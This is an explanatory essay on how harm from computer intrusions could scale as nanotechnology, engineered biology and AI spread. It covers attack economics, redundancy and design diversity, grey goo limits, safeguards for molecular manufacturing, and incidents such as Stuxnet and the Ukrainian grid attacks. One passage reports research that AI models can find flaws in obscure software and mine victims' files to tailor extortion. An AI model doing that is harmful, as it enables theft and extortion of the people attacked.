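# How the harm from computer intrusions could grow as nanotechnology, engineered biology and advanced AI spread

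## What an intrusion can do, and what limits the harm

A computer intrusion is gaining access to a computer system, or command of it, without permission. Most intrusions so far have caused losses of money, data and time. In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a book about machines that would build things molecule by molecule. Since then a fairly small number of writers have argued that the same kinds of intrusion could do far more harm once computers run such machines, equipment that makes DNA, or AI systems that act on their own. How seriously to take their arguments depends partly on the technologies and partly on what usually limits the harm from an ordinary intrusion.

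### From flaw to effect

An intrusion usually starts with a vulnerability, a flaw in a system that an intruder can use. The flaw may be in the hardware, the firmware (the software built into a device), the operating system, or the users' habits. In the 2017 Foresight Institute paper *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann judged the operating system to be the easiest way in at the time.

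An exploit is a program or technique that uses a vulnerability to gain access. A vulnerability is a zero-day if the people who could fix it do not know about it, which gives the intruder a head start until they find out. Some intruders buy a stolen password instead.

An intruder can do roughly what a computer's rightful user can, including reading, changing or locking files and sending orders to any equipment the computer runs. Sending orders matters most for what follows, because computers called industrial control systems run physical equipment such as power stations, pumps and factories, and an intruder who takes one over can control that equipment.

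### The price of one more victim

Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, compares two kinds of door lock in *Class Breaks* (2017), on the blog Schneier on Security. A burglar who picks mechanical locks needs skill and time for each one. With the electronic locks that hotels use, one clever person can find a flaw in the design and write a program that makes a key card for every door. Nearly all the work is done before the first door opens. If that person publishes the program, people with no skill can open the doors too. If the locks are online, somebody in another country can open all of them at once.

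Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used the same difference to explain why only a small fraction of internet users seemed to fall victim in any year, even though close to two billion people were online in 2010, many without even basic precautions. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, he separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on how many people are attacked, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. Scalable attacks reach orders of magnitude more people. A targeted attacker can make up for that only by picking victims worth far more than the average, which works if a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can tell who they are.

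Attacking many people at once is cheap. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023), a study of the trade in password-stealing programs, reports that a licence for such a program costs $125 to $200 a month, a million spam emails cost $100 to $500, and a million targeted addresses cost $25 to $50. At the top of those ranges, the emails and addresses together cost about a twentieth of a cent per person. Access to one infected machine then sells for a median of $5. An attack can cost other people much more than it costs the attacker. When someone paid a few hundred dollars to rent 24,000 hijacked devices and flood Krebs on Security, the journalist Brian Krebs's news site, the extra consumption cost about $324,000, or $13.50 a device.

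With extra victims nearly free, it may seem odd that intruders leave so many people alone. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, account for it with what they call a toy model:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

If each victim yields $1, a flaw that costs $1 million to find and exploit earns a profit of $9 million in a program with 10 million users. A flaw in a program with 10,000 users brings in only $10,000, and although it is probably easier to find, it is not a thousand times easier. Thieves therefore target widely used programs. Because they have so many victims, they treat them all alike, typically by encrypting everyone's files and demanding a ransom, whatever the files contain. Attackers have had to choose between reaching many victims and tailoring the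 attack to each one. Carlini and colleagues point out that AI models weaken this constraint, since they can look for flaws in obscure software and can also read through each victim's files for whatever is worth most.

The formula describes thieves, though, who have a reason to limit the harm they do because their victims must still be able to pay. It does not describe a government preparing for war, or a group that wants destruction for its own sake. Peterson and colleagues thought the world had survived its insecure software only because attacks were not yet very sophisticated and the states with the best ones were not seriously using them. If that is right, much of people's protection depends on the price of skilled labour and on attackers' motives, and either can change without any technical warning signs.

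### Three factors, and a worked case

The harm from an intrusion depends on how many machines the intruder reaches, what each machine can do, and how long it takes before somebody stops the damage and repairs it. As a rough sum:

harm = machines misused × harm per machine per day × days until repair

The figures that follow are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose an intruder reaches 10,000 machines and misuses 1% of them, or 100 machines, before the defenders shut the intrusion down.

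If the machines are office computers, and each one out of action costs its owner $500 a day, the owners lose $500,000 over ten days of repairs, but nobody is hurt. If they are cars, and each misused car kills or badly injures two people, 200 people are killed or badly injured. A crash takes seconds and deaths can't be reversed, so a slow response matters here mainly because it lets the intruder use more cars.

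Now suppose the 100 machines make a product that copies itself. Each machine releases one item, and the number of items doubles every day.

| Time until the damage stops | Office computers | Cars | Self-copying product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $500,000 | 200 people | 102,400 items |
| 20 days | $1 million | 200 people | about 105 million items |
| 30 days | $1.5 million | 200 people | about 107 billion items |

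For the computers and the cars, the number of machines limits the harm. An intruder who misused all 10,000 machines instead of 100 would do a hundred times the damage, but could do no more. For the self-copying product, the 100 machines only set the starting count. If the defenders had saved 99 of them, the single item from the last machine would still have multiplied to 100 in less than a week, because that takes fewer than seven daily doublings. Cleaning the computers would not remove items that had already left the building.

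Growth like this eventually stops, because copies run short of raw material or of hosts to infect, and because people fight back. The figure of 107 billion is therefore a calculation, not a forecast. But while the doubling lasts, ten more days multiplies the total by about a thousand, whereas ten more days with broken office computers adds a fixed amount to the losses.

Repair can also take far longer than the intrusion when nothing copies itself. An intrusion into the US electric grid might last an afternoon, but Peterson and colleagues wrote that it could break equipment that would take months, and arguably years, to replace, and leave a region of several states without power. They cite damage estimates of up to $1 trillion from the insurer Lloyd's.

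### Six ways the harm can grow

Each of these changes one of the three factors, or adds harm from outside the sum altogether.

- Physical reach: computers take charge of things that can injure people, which raises what each machine can do. Schneier wrote that connected devices had given the internet "hands and feet", a line that ITPro's *IoT could cause a worldwide catastrophe, warns Bruce Schneier* picked up.
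- Self-copying products: the intruder gets a machine to make a replicator, meaning a machine or organism that can make copies of itself. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, put the worry into general circulation. "A bomb is blown up only once," wrote Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, whereas one self-copying robot can become many. Joy thought that copying inside a computer network could at worst take the network down. That was a fair line to draw in 2000, but it is less clean now that networks run pumps and cars.
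- Spread of skill to less able attackers: experts build an attack once, and others reuse it. Peterson and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, an elite piece of sabotage software that weaker attackers later copied from. More people with the means also makes it likelier that one of them wants ruin and not money.
- Shared flaws: one vulnerability is present in many machines, so one exploit works on all of them. Schneier compares burglary, which hits a few houses a year, with a flood, which hits the whole street or nobody. Unlike a flood, an intruder goes looking for the weak point and adapts to the defences.
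- Disabled safeguards: the intruder switches off the alarm, limit or check that would have ended the damage early, which lengthens the time factor. Most modern safeguards are themselves software, and are only as sound as the computers they run on.
- Retaliation between states: the largest harm comes from the response. Peterson and colleagues describe a "Hobbesian Trap", in which no side wants a war but each has reason to strike first for fear that the other will. They had advanced nanotechnology in mind, but the logic does not need it.

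Retaliation fits the three-factor sum worst. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) would class it as a second-order effect, meaning an unintended consequence of the first harm, such as political breakdown after mass unemployment. An intrusion that does very little damage can still provoke large-scale retaliation, and the number of machines affected doesn't indicate how large it will be.

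### Nanotechnology, biology and AI in 2026

Nanotechnology is the making or use of structures measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. The word covers very different things. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, notes that carbon nanotubes and folded DNA shapes count as nanotechnology but not as atomically precise manufacturing, because they give no way to make large objects to a programmed design. To keep the two apart, Drexler and Pamlin (2013), in *Nano-solutions for the 21st century*, sort fabrication methods into four levels:

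- Level 1 covers chemical synthesis, the bulk production of nanomaterials, the printing of computer chips, and biotechnology. Large industries use all of these.
- Level 2 covers large molecules that assemble themselves into a designed shape, and microscope probes that push single atoms around on a surface. Both work. With probes, a typical product in 2013 was a single structure of a hundred to a thousand atoms.
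- Level 3 would be artificial devices that build other molecules under programmed control, as the ribosome does in a living cell when it makes proteins. Laboratories have shown the principle, but no industry runs on it.
- Level 4 would be huge arrays of such devices, whose tiny products later stages of assembly join into objects of everyday size.

Level 4 is what other writers call molecular manufacturing, and a desktop version of it is a nanofactory. Nobody has built one as of December 2026. The machinery would be able to make more machinery like itself. Drexler and Pamlin count this as an economic advantage, since it spreads the starting cost over more and more equipment until machinery costs less than a hundredth of what it does in present industry. The same property could put such equipment in the last column of the table above.

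Engineered biology, the design and alteration of living things, already exists. Commercial machines make DNA from a sequence in a computer file. A strand of DNA is not an organism and does not copy itself in a tube, so turning the file into something that spreads takes a good deal of laboratory work. But organisms do copy themselves, so self-copying does not depend on Level 4 technology. Peterson and colleagues report that writers have not seen catastrophic risk below Level 4, yet biotechnology is in Level 1, and the same paper treats biological attack as a serious and earlier danger. The levels rank technologies by what they can make and are a poor guide to how much harm they can do.

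Advanced AI also exists, at least in part. In 2026 AI models write software, find vulnerabilities and carry out long tasks on computers with little or no supervision. Artificial general intelligence, by which Peterson and colleagues mean a system that beats people at every intellectual task, does not exist. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In that respect AI resembles a self-copying product, except that every working copy needs expensive chips.

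### Disaster, catastrophe, extinction

A disaster kills many people or does great damage in one city, region or country, while the rest of the world can still send help. Misusing all 10,000 cars in the example would be a disaster, killing or badly injuring 20,000 people. A catastrophe affects the whole world. Chin suggests a threshold of several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. The U.S. Code has defined global catastrophic risk similarly since December 2022, as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilization worldwide.

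In American law, "existential risk" means only extinction, the death of every human being. Chin uses the term more broadly, for anything that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, including a permanent collapse with survivors.

People can easily underestimate how much harder it would be to cause extinction than a catastrophe. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued that even a hostile AI could not easily kill everyone. A product that doubles every day could spread from one laboratory and cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it. To kill everyone, it would also have to reach people on remote islands and in sealed shelters, and keep spreading long after everyone knew about it and was trying to avoid it.

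## 1986–2009: Molecular manufacturing and plans to make it safe by design

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler described machines he called assemblers, which would follow a program to bond molecules together in chosen places. With the right program an assembler could build another assembler, which would make it a replicator. Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute the year the book came out, to promote these technologies and prevent careless or malicious misuse of them.

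Drexler argued that replicators and advanced AI would both need trustworthy hardware and software. Software companies usually sell a product and then fix the flaws that turn up. That works well enough if a failure means an office loses a day's work, but if the computer directing a replicator failed, there might be no chance to fix anything. So Drexler looked at how engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts. One of their main methods is redundancy, using more parts than the job needs.

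### A bridge with spare cables

Drexler's example was a bridge hanging from cables that occasionally break. According to the book's web edition, the arithmetic is faulty, but it is easy to redo.

Suppose the bridge needs five working cables, each cable has a 1 in 365 chance of failing on any given day, and a crew replaces broken cables overnight. With five cables, the bridge falls the first time one fails, after 73 days on average. With six, it falls only if two fail on the same day. Six cables make 15 possible pairs, so the daily chance is about 15 × (1/365)², or 1 in 8,900, and the bridge lasts about 24 years on average. With ten cables, it falls only if six fail on the same day. Ten cables make 210 possible groups of six, so the daily chance is about 210 × (1/365)⁶, and the bridge lasts about 30 billion years on average.

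All this assumes that the cables fail independently. Suppose instead that an electronic clamp holds each cable, every clamp runs the same program, and an intruder has a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of finding a flaw that opens all the clamps at once.

| Cables | Average life, random failures only | Average life with the intruder as well |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73 days | 73 days |
| 6 | 24 years | 22 years |
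| 7 | 3,800 years | 256 years |
| 8 | 700,000 years | 274 years |
| 10 | 30 billion years | 274 years |

The intruder needs 100,000 days on average, or 274 years. From the eighth cable onwards, extra cables add practically nothing to that time, so even a bridge with a hundred cables would last no longer. The engineers could still correctly report that random failure would take billions of years to bring it down.

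The usual answer is design diversity, which means building the spare parts to different designs so that no single flaw is in all of them. Say five of the ten cables have one kind of clamp and five have another, and the intruder has the same odds against each kind. An intruder who finds a flaw can now drop only five cables, and the other five hold the bridge up as long as none of them breaks. If the crew can fix the flaw overnight, the bridge lasts about 10,000 years on average. If the fix takes 30 days, there is about a one in three chance that one of the remaining cables breaks in the meantime, and the average life falls to roughly 400 years. So diversity mostly gives people time to fix the flaw, and its value depends on how fast they do it. It also costs more, since both kinds of clamp have to be designed and maintained, and it fails if the two kinds turn out to contain the same chip.

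### Doubling, and what would slow it

A replicator that goes wrong keeps copying itself, and a well-known calculation in Drexler's book shows how quickly the copies could multiply. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the subject, reprints it. Drexler assumed that a replicator contains a billion atoms and handles a million atoms a second, so it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions. One replicator working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. But if every copy also makes copies, the number doubles every 1,000 seconds. There would be about a thousand replicators after ten doublings, a million after 20 and a billion after 30, which takes a little over eight hours. After ten hours there would be about 69 billion. Drexler added that the replicators would run out of the chemicals they feed on long before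 their numbers became astronomical.

"Grey goo" is the fear that self-copying machines could eat living things until none were left. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first paper to put numbers on it. Robert Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, assumed that the smallest plausible machine would have about 70 million atoms and copy itself in about 100 seconds. All the living matter on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, and 23% of that is carbon that such machines could build with. If nothing slowed them down, the descendants of one machine would use up that carbon in about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

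Several things would slow them down.

- Distance: machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point. An attacker could cut this to about six hours by releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced places.
- Feedstock: the designs of the time used much more sulphur than living things contain. Waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower, though a better design might need less.
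- Energy: diamond-like machines store more energy than the plants and animals they would be made from, so there might not be enough chemical energy to convert everything. Rock has almost no usable energy in it, and Freitas did not regard the ground itself as being at much risk.
- Heat: building a kilogram of machinery would give off about 100 megajoules.

Heat matters most. By Freitas's figures, converting all living matter into replicators would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. Over two hours, that is nearly 400 times the heat the Earth gets from the Sun, and it would ignite the living matter the replicators were consuming. Over 20 months, it is 5 or 6% of the Sun's heat and would warm the Earth by about 4 °C, which Freitas thought was close to the warming that climate monitoring would detect immediately. Freitas concluded that fast replicators would be easy to detect from their heat, while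 slow ones would leave people time to respond.

That conclusion is less reassuring than it looks, because the 20-month estimate depends on two assumptions. The first is that the machines give off a lot of heat as they build. If building a kilogram gave off only 0.1 megajoules, the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water the machines work in, although Freitas knew of no design close to that efficient. The second is that replicators digest whatever they destroy. Peter McCluskey objected that they could cut living things into pieces and leave most of the digesting for later. If they converted a tenth of what they took and stored the rest, destruction could spread about ten times as fast as the heat limit suggests, and McCluskey saw no reason to think this was the worst they could do.

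Freitas considered attackers who wanted to cause destruction. Their machines would multiply quietly, then stop copying and attack all at once. While the machines were multiplying, the defenders would be better prepared and more efficient, and they would benefit from breaking a machine being easier than building one. Once the attack began, only the advantage in preparation would remain in full.

Of the cases in the paper, the airborne one gives the shortest warning. Solar-powered machines build copies of themselves from elements in the air and block out the sunlight. Ordinary instruments would detect the loss once 1% of the light had gone, about three and a half hours before all of it was gone. Freitas thought that better dust monitors could detect the machines much earlier, and proposed clearing the air with net-carrying nanorobots, 88 kg of them launched from each of a million sites. This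 defence could work only if somebody had built the nanorobots and put them in place beforehand.

Freitas also thought the highest near-term risk might come from much simpler replicators that could eat only one material, such as the rubber in tyres or the tar in roads, and that traffic could spread. Even a simple replicator would take deliberate work to build. Freitas considered it very unlikely that one able to eat the whole living world would arise by accident, so somebody would have to build it or break into equipment that could.

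### Sealed laboratories and limited assemblers

Drexler's plan in *Engines of Creation* was to keep research separate from production. Researchers would use sealed assembler laboratories, tiny chambers in which they could build anything, including things designed to be dangerous, but from which only information could leave. In a later account of the plan, the Foresight Institute explains that containment should be easy at this scale because a centimetre of wall is as thick to a machine a thousandth of a millimetre across as kilometres of wall would be to a person. A spark of static electricity is also enough to incinerate such a machine. A researcher in Texas could run experiments in a Maine laboratory by remote control.

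The wall does little to protect the information an intruder wants. The experiments produce design files, and a laboratory that people run from another state must be on a network. Someone who broke in would get the design library, including any dangerous designs that researchers had made to study. To use one, the intruder would still need a machine outside the laboratory that could build it.

Drexler proposed that the machines outside should be limited assemblers, which could make only products that had passed inspection and could not copy themselves. Foresight imagined them making everything from running shoes to supercomputers, with the designer's royalty as perhaps the main cost. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who worked on cryptography before turning to nanotechnology, thought ordinary laws would be enough for devices that can't replicate.

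An intruder would try to defeat the approval check. Suppose each assembler looks for a digital signature, a code that only the approving office can produce, before it makes anything. Whoever steals the office's signing key can approve a weapon, and every limited assembler in the world will accept the approval. If an assembler has general tools restricted only by software, the intruder can then use it to make anything those tools can build. The stolen key is much less dangerous if the limit is physical, because an assembler whose tools can only make shoes can't make a weapon even with a valid signature.

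Foresight assumed that somebody would eventually escape regulation and build new weapons. It meant the rules to buy time to develop defences, including what Drexler called active shields, networks of devices that would automatically find and stop dangerous replicators.

### Control by broadcast

Merkle's own proposal, the broadcast architecture, takes the instructions out of the replicator. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, an ordinary large computer works out what to do and sends very simple orders to a great many tiny constructors at once, such as to move an arm one nanometre to the left. In an early version, the orders travel as sound and the constructors get their energy from chemical fuel around them. A living cell works similarly, with the DNA in its nucleus sending out chemical messages that up to ten million ribosomes follow to make proteins.

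A constructor like this has no blueprint to copy. If one escaped, it would do nothing, and if someone unplugged the computer, all the constructors would stop. That deals with runaway copying very well, and Freitas and Merkle call the design "inherently safe". They also list another advantage, which is that its operators can quickly redirect it to build something new.

An intruder who takes over the computer can also redirect millions of devices at once, because they already obey whoever is sending. Broadcasting therefore removes many small independent risks but makes safety depend on that one computer. If the owners notice in time, they can stop the harm by switching it off, as long as the intruder has made only ordinary objects. Sufficiently versatile constructors, however, could have built something that carries its own blueprint and can keep doing harm without the broadcast.

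### The Foresight guidelines

In 1999 and 2000 the Foresight Institute and its sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, turned these ideas into a voluntary code, the Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology. They took the rules that biologists had adopted for genetic engineering in the 1970s as a rough model. Freitas and Merkle, who both helped to draft the guidelines, give the text. Its central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The design rules include:

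- encrypting any blueprint that a device carries, so that a copying error turns it into nonsense
- encrypting the instructions sent to devices, to discourage piracy and irresponsible spread
- audit trails, so that people can trace what has replicated
- expiry dates, after which a device stops working
- dependence on broadcast signals, or on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature

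Encrypting the blueprint is a way to prevent evolution. Normally a random copying error might produce a slightly different machine that still works, and in time a population of machines could evolve. If the blueprint is encrypted, one wrong bit scrambles the decrypted version, so random errors would almost never produce a working machine. Someone with the key could still change the design by decrypting the blueprint, editing it and encrypting it again. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the use of encryption to prevent hijacking was the most interesting idea in the guidelines, and wondered whether living cells had ever evolved a similar defense against viruses.

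An intruder with the keys could take command of devices already in use. They could change what a medical device does inside a patient, or bring its expiry date forward so that it stops without warning. They could also push back the date on devices that were supposed to stop, and could probably alter the audit trail. The artificial vitamin is harder to defeat by computer intrusion because it depends less on computers than any other safeguard in the list. Devices that run out of it stop whatever their instructions are. To keep them running, an intruder would have to obtain a supply or get somebody's equipment to make one.

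Zyvex, which employed Freitas and Merkle, became the first company to support the guidelines, in June 2000. Dyson thought the guidelines might be a bit too cautious, but said that people could relax them later. They also influenced a 2003 bill in the US House of Representatives that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, covering self-replicating machines, encryption and defensive technologies. The law Congress passed narrowed this to a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible.

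### Factories in place of replicators

By then the proposals had changed. In 2003 Chris Phoenix, who had founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology with Mike Treder, published *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, a detailed plan for a nanofactory filled with small fabricators. He worked through its power supply, assembly steps and resistance to radiation damage, and concluded that it should be able to duplicate itself.

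Phoenix and Drexler argued in 2004 that such factories made free-living replicators unnecessary. According to the Center, a grey goo machine would need to combine five abilities in one tiny package: moving around, protecting itself with a shell, carrying and reading its own plans, digesting whatever it found, and building. The fabricators in a nanofactory can only build, and they are inert once removed. The Center held that molecular manufacturing carried no risk of producing grey goo by accident. The press covered the paper as a retreat, and Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* lists headlines to that effect, including one from the BBC. But Drexler still thought the technology was dangerous. In the passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he and Phoenix say that weapons would be easier to build than runaway replicators and more likely to attract money, so the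 danger is best thought of in terms of military competition.

The change from replicators to factories limits an intruder in some ways but not others. A factory can't move on its own, and it needs power, feedstock and somebody to run it. But it can still make more factories, and their number could keep doubling for as long as people supplied them.

The Center proposed restricting what each factory would make. In a report quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers*, the Center says that advanced nanotechnology without controls would probably be extremely dangerous. But the factories would be small and easy to smuggle or duplicate, so control would be hard once unrestricted ones had spread. Rules that were too strict would make matters worse by encouraging people to release unrestricted versions.

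The intruder's target here is the factory's controller, which blocks the production of forbidden things, and one successful intrusion may be enough. Removing the restrictions from a phone affects only that phone, but an unrestricted nanofactory can make a second, which can make a third. The manufacturer can send a correction to every factory it has sold, but the copies won't receive it. A fast repair made design diversity worth having in the bridge example, but here it protects only the factories that nobody has unlocked yet.

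Freitas and Merkle describe the kinds of people who might do the unlocking. The Center had warned that the world probably could not tolerate "script kiddies" releasing modified versions of goo. In the early 2000s, the best virus writers often published their programs without releasing them, and script kiddies, who were less skilled, downloaded the programs and released them. One Austrian programmer had put a virus generator online, where users answered a series of questions to choose the damage they wanted. It displayed a warning that spreading the viruses was illegal.

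A fictional scenario in the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Nano Tomorrows* also considered theft by governments. It is written as a 2019 report by an American presidential commission. In 2017, hackers later found to have been paid by Russia leak a company's nano-assembly plans. The plans are too incomplete to build anything from, but they reveal how far private researchers have got, and within a year the United States announces a crash programme. The Center said its scenarios were not predictions, but the theft of an unfinished design is at least a plausible way for an intrusion to matter years before any factory exists.

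The futurist Jamais Cascio, by contrast, saw the risk of leaks as a reason to lean towards openness. In a passage that Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology* reproduces, he argues that a closed project that leaks may be worse than an open one, because the secrets reach committed attackers but not the people who might have worked on defences. He also admits that nobody would last long if the means to blow up the planet became common knowledge. His argument seems fairly strong for software flaws, which defenders can fix once they know about them. It seems weaker for weapons, because knowing a weapon's design may not help anyone to stop it.

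### Joy's objection

Bill Joy's central argument in his 2000 essay was that guarding the machinery does little good if people need only copy a file. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large, visible plants, which governments could watch. Joy thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require mainly knowledge, which would put them within reach of individuals or small groups. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", which self-replication would amplify. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should give up developing the most dangerous technologies and limit their pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

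Freitas and Merkle thought a broad ban would make the world more dangerous. They argued that it would fail somewhere, and that it would stop the responsible groups who would otherwise work on defences. They quoted the law professor Glenn Reynolds on Britain, which barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875 and later had German missiles fall on London. The example is rather weak evidence, since many other things happened in between. They preferred the narrower ban Freitas had proposed in 2000, on physical machines that forage and copy themselves on their own. It would still allow simulations, and infrared satellites would watch for unexplained hot spots. They conceded that a safe version of a technology does not stop anyone from building a dangerous one.

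Joy called the proposed defensive shield "outlandishly dangerous" in its own right. But by late 2003 he was saying that since the technologies wouldn't stop on their own, people should do what they could to give "the good guys a head start".

Joy's phrase leaves out the fact that a design file does nothing without a machine that can follow it. Knowledge becomes destructive in this way only once such machines are common, which makes the general-purpose nanofactory the important case. Joy's argument, like the safeguards it criticised, therefore depends on whether anybody can build one.

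### Can anyone build it?

Many scientists doubted that molecular manufacturing would work. The most prominent was the chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering a new form of carbon. The encyclopedia article *Molecular assembler* calls his two main objections "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers", the names people still use. The first is that a chemical reaction involves a number of atoms close together, and a machine that controlled every one of them would need more fingers than could fit, since the fingers are made of atoms too. The second is that an atom that has bonded to the finger carrying it may not come off where the builder wants it.

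Drexler and several colleagues replied in 2001 that nobody had proposed fingers of this kind. An assembler would hold one reactive molecule and press it against the right place on the product, where it would bond through an ordinary chemical reaction. They noted that enzymes and ribosomes build complicated molecules without gripping each atom. In a published exchange with Drexler in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make the hard, dry materials that molecular manufacturing promised. Drexler replied that the proposal was for machinery in a dry environment, and that enzymes showed only that guided chemistry was possible.

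The physicist Richard Jones made a more moderate case. He accepted that nanoscale machines can exist, since every cell is full of them, but thought Drexler had chosen the wrong kind. At that scale, heat keeps everything shaking and surfaces stick to each other. Living machinery is soft and wet and uses both effects, whereas they would hinder tiny rigid gears and bearings. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they had found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanoscale machines were possible, and recommended that regulators concentrate on more immediate problems, such as the safety of nanoparticles.

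In 2006 the US National Research Council published the study that Congress had asked for. It concluded that theorists could calculate what molecular manufacturing systems might do, but that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient they would be, and it recommended experiments to find out. That was probably the fairest summary at the time. Smalley had not shown that molecular manufacturing was impossible. Drexler could point to the ribosome as proof that programmed assembly works in water, but he had no comparable proof for building diamond in a vacuum.

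Some of the trouble came from people arguing about different books. In notes of a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler says that *Engines of Creation* used a looser standard of proof and covered a wider range of possibilities than *Nanosystems*, the technical book of 1992. He also says that the 1986 book never argued that an assembler could build literally anything, although one of its headings reads "universal assembler".

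The designs are still far ahead of laboratory work. The calculations in Freitas use an arm that places about a million molecules a second, whereas the microscope probes that Drexler and Pamlin described typically made one structure of no more than a thousand atoms. In 2025, 39 years after *Engines of Creation*, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing published what may be the first comprehensive description of an experimental route to a working nanofactory that could make products of everyday size. The publication is a step forward for the field, but what it describes is a plan for experiments.

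AI has so far helped most with the biological approach. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to three scientists for designing proteins and predicting their shapes by computer, and Drexler's 1986 route to the assembler started with engineered proteins. Researchers can now use computers to design many new proteins that fold as intended, which brings closer the soft, wet machinery that Jones favoured. AI may also shorten the design work for hard, dry machinery, but researchers would still have to show in a laboratory that a tool can place one molecule after another without mistakes, and then make it work millions of times faster. An intruder who broke into the computers of every group in the field in December 2026 could steal plans and simulations, but none of those groups would have a nanofactory to run them on.

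## 2010–2017: Intrusions begin to damage machinery and services

Nanofactories did not exist, but intruders could already reach pumps, generators and centrifuges. In 2007 the Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, ran a test called Aurora. According to Utility Dive, it showed that a remote attacker could damage a generator through its circuit breakers. The laboratory had chosen the machine, however, and nobody was defending it. Between 2010 and 2017 several real attacks showed what intruders could do to equipment that other people were running.

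### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a sabotage program aimed at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. It reached the industrial control system for the plant's centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and changed their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. In late 2009 or early 2010 Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, or about 12% of the 8,692 installed at the peak, according to the Christian Science Monitor's count. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, noted that Iran's centrifuges often broke, but that this was more breakage than they expected.

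Estimates of the delay differ widely. Guterl (2012), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said the damage set Iran's nuclear industry back by 18 months or more. The institute that published the work of Albright and colleagues later concluded, in a passage quoted by Iran Times, that Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium. The institute's account is the better supported of the two because it draws on international inspectors' reports. The institute added that Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type, in which case losing 1,000 mattered more than it seems.

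Stuxnet also spread to roughly 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran. It did no physical damage outside Natanz, because it acted only on equipment arranged like the plant's. Encyclopedia.pub repeats the common explanation that a programming error let it escape from the plant on an engineer's computer. The security company Symantec traced the infections it studied to five organisations in Iran, which suggests the program may have spread from the plant's suppliers instead.

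### What weaker attackers copied

Peterson and colleagues claim, without offering evidence, that less able attackers later reused Stuxnet. The claim is partly true. Within weeks of Stuxnet's discovery, ordinary criminals were using one of the Windows vulnerabilities it had exploited to spread their own software. In 2014, Kaspersky, a Russian security company, was still detecting attempts to use that vulnerability on millions of computers.

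No weaker attacker is known to have reused the part of Stuxnet that damaged centrifuges. Its makers had designed it for one plant, and it would do nothing at a waterworks. In 2016 the security company FireEye described a program that imitated Stuxnet's method of feeding operators false readings, but it worked only on a simulation. The claim about reuse therefore holds for Stuxnet's way of getting into computers but is weak for its way of breaking machines. Later attackers either wrote new programs for industrial equipment or used the controls as an operator would.

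### Ukraine's grid

On 23 December 2015 intruders took over control computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and switched off the power. They hit all three within 30 minutes, according to NDTV. Defense Daily reported that at one company they disconnected 30 substations and cut off 80,000 customers. They also damaged control computers to slow the repairs, and flooded the call centres with calls so that customers could not report the blackout. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from the American electricity industry's security centre, E-ISAC, gives the total as up to 225,000 customers for several hours.

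Crews restored power the same day by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. Repairing the computers took far longer, and the companies were still working under constraints more than two months later.

In December 2016 a second attack hit a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut off about a fifth of the city's electricity for roughly an hour. The intruders automated more of the work this time, with a program that could send commands to the breakers itself. E-ISAC's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) analyses that program. Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers had also tried to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment before it burns out, so that crews who hurried to restore power by hand would damage the equipment. That part of the attack failed. If Slowik is right, the attackers had learned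 from the quick recovery in 2015 and tried to exploit it.

### A safety system in Saudi Arabia

Many chemical plants have separate computers used only to shut the plant down if pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. In 2017 intruders reached the safety computers of a Saudi petrochemical plant and tried to install their own program on them. The attempt caused an error that the computers registered as a fault, so they shut down part of the plant in June and again in August. The attack injured nobody, and no damage to the equipment is publicly known. The owner has never published a full account, so it is unclear how long the recovery took.

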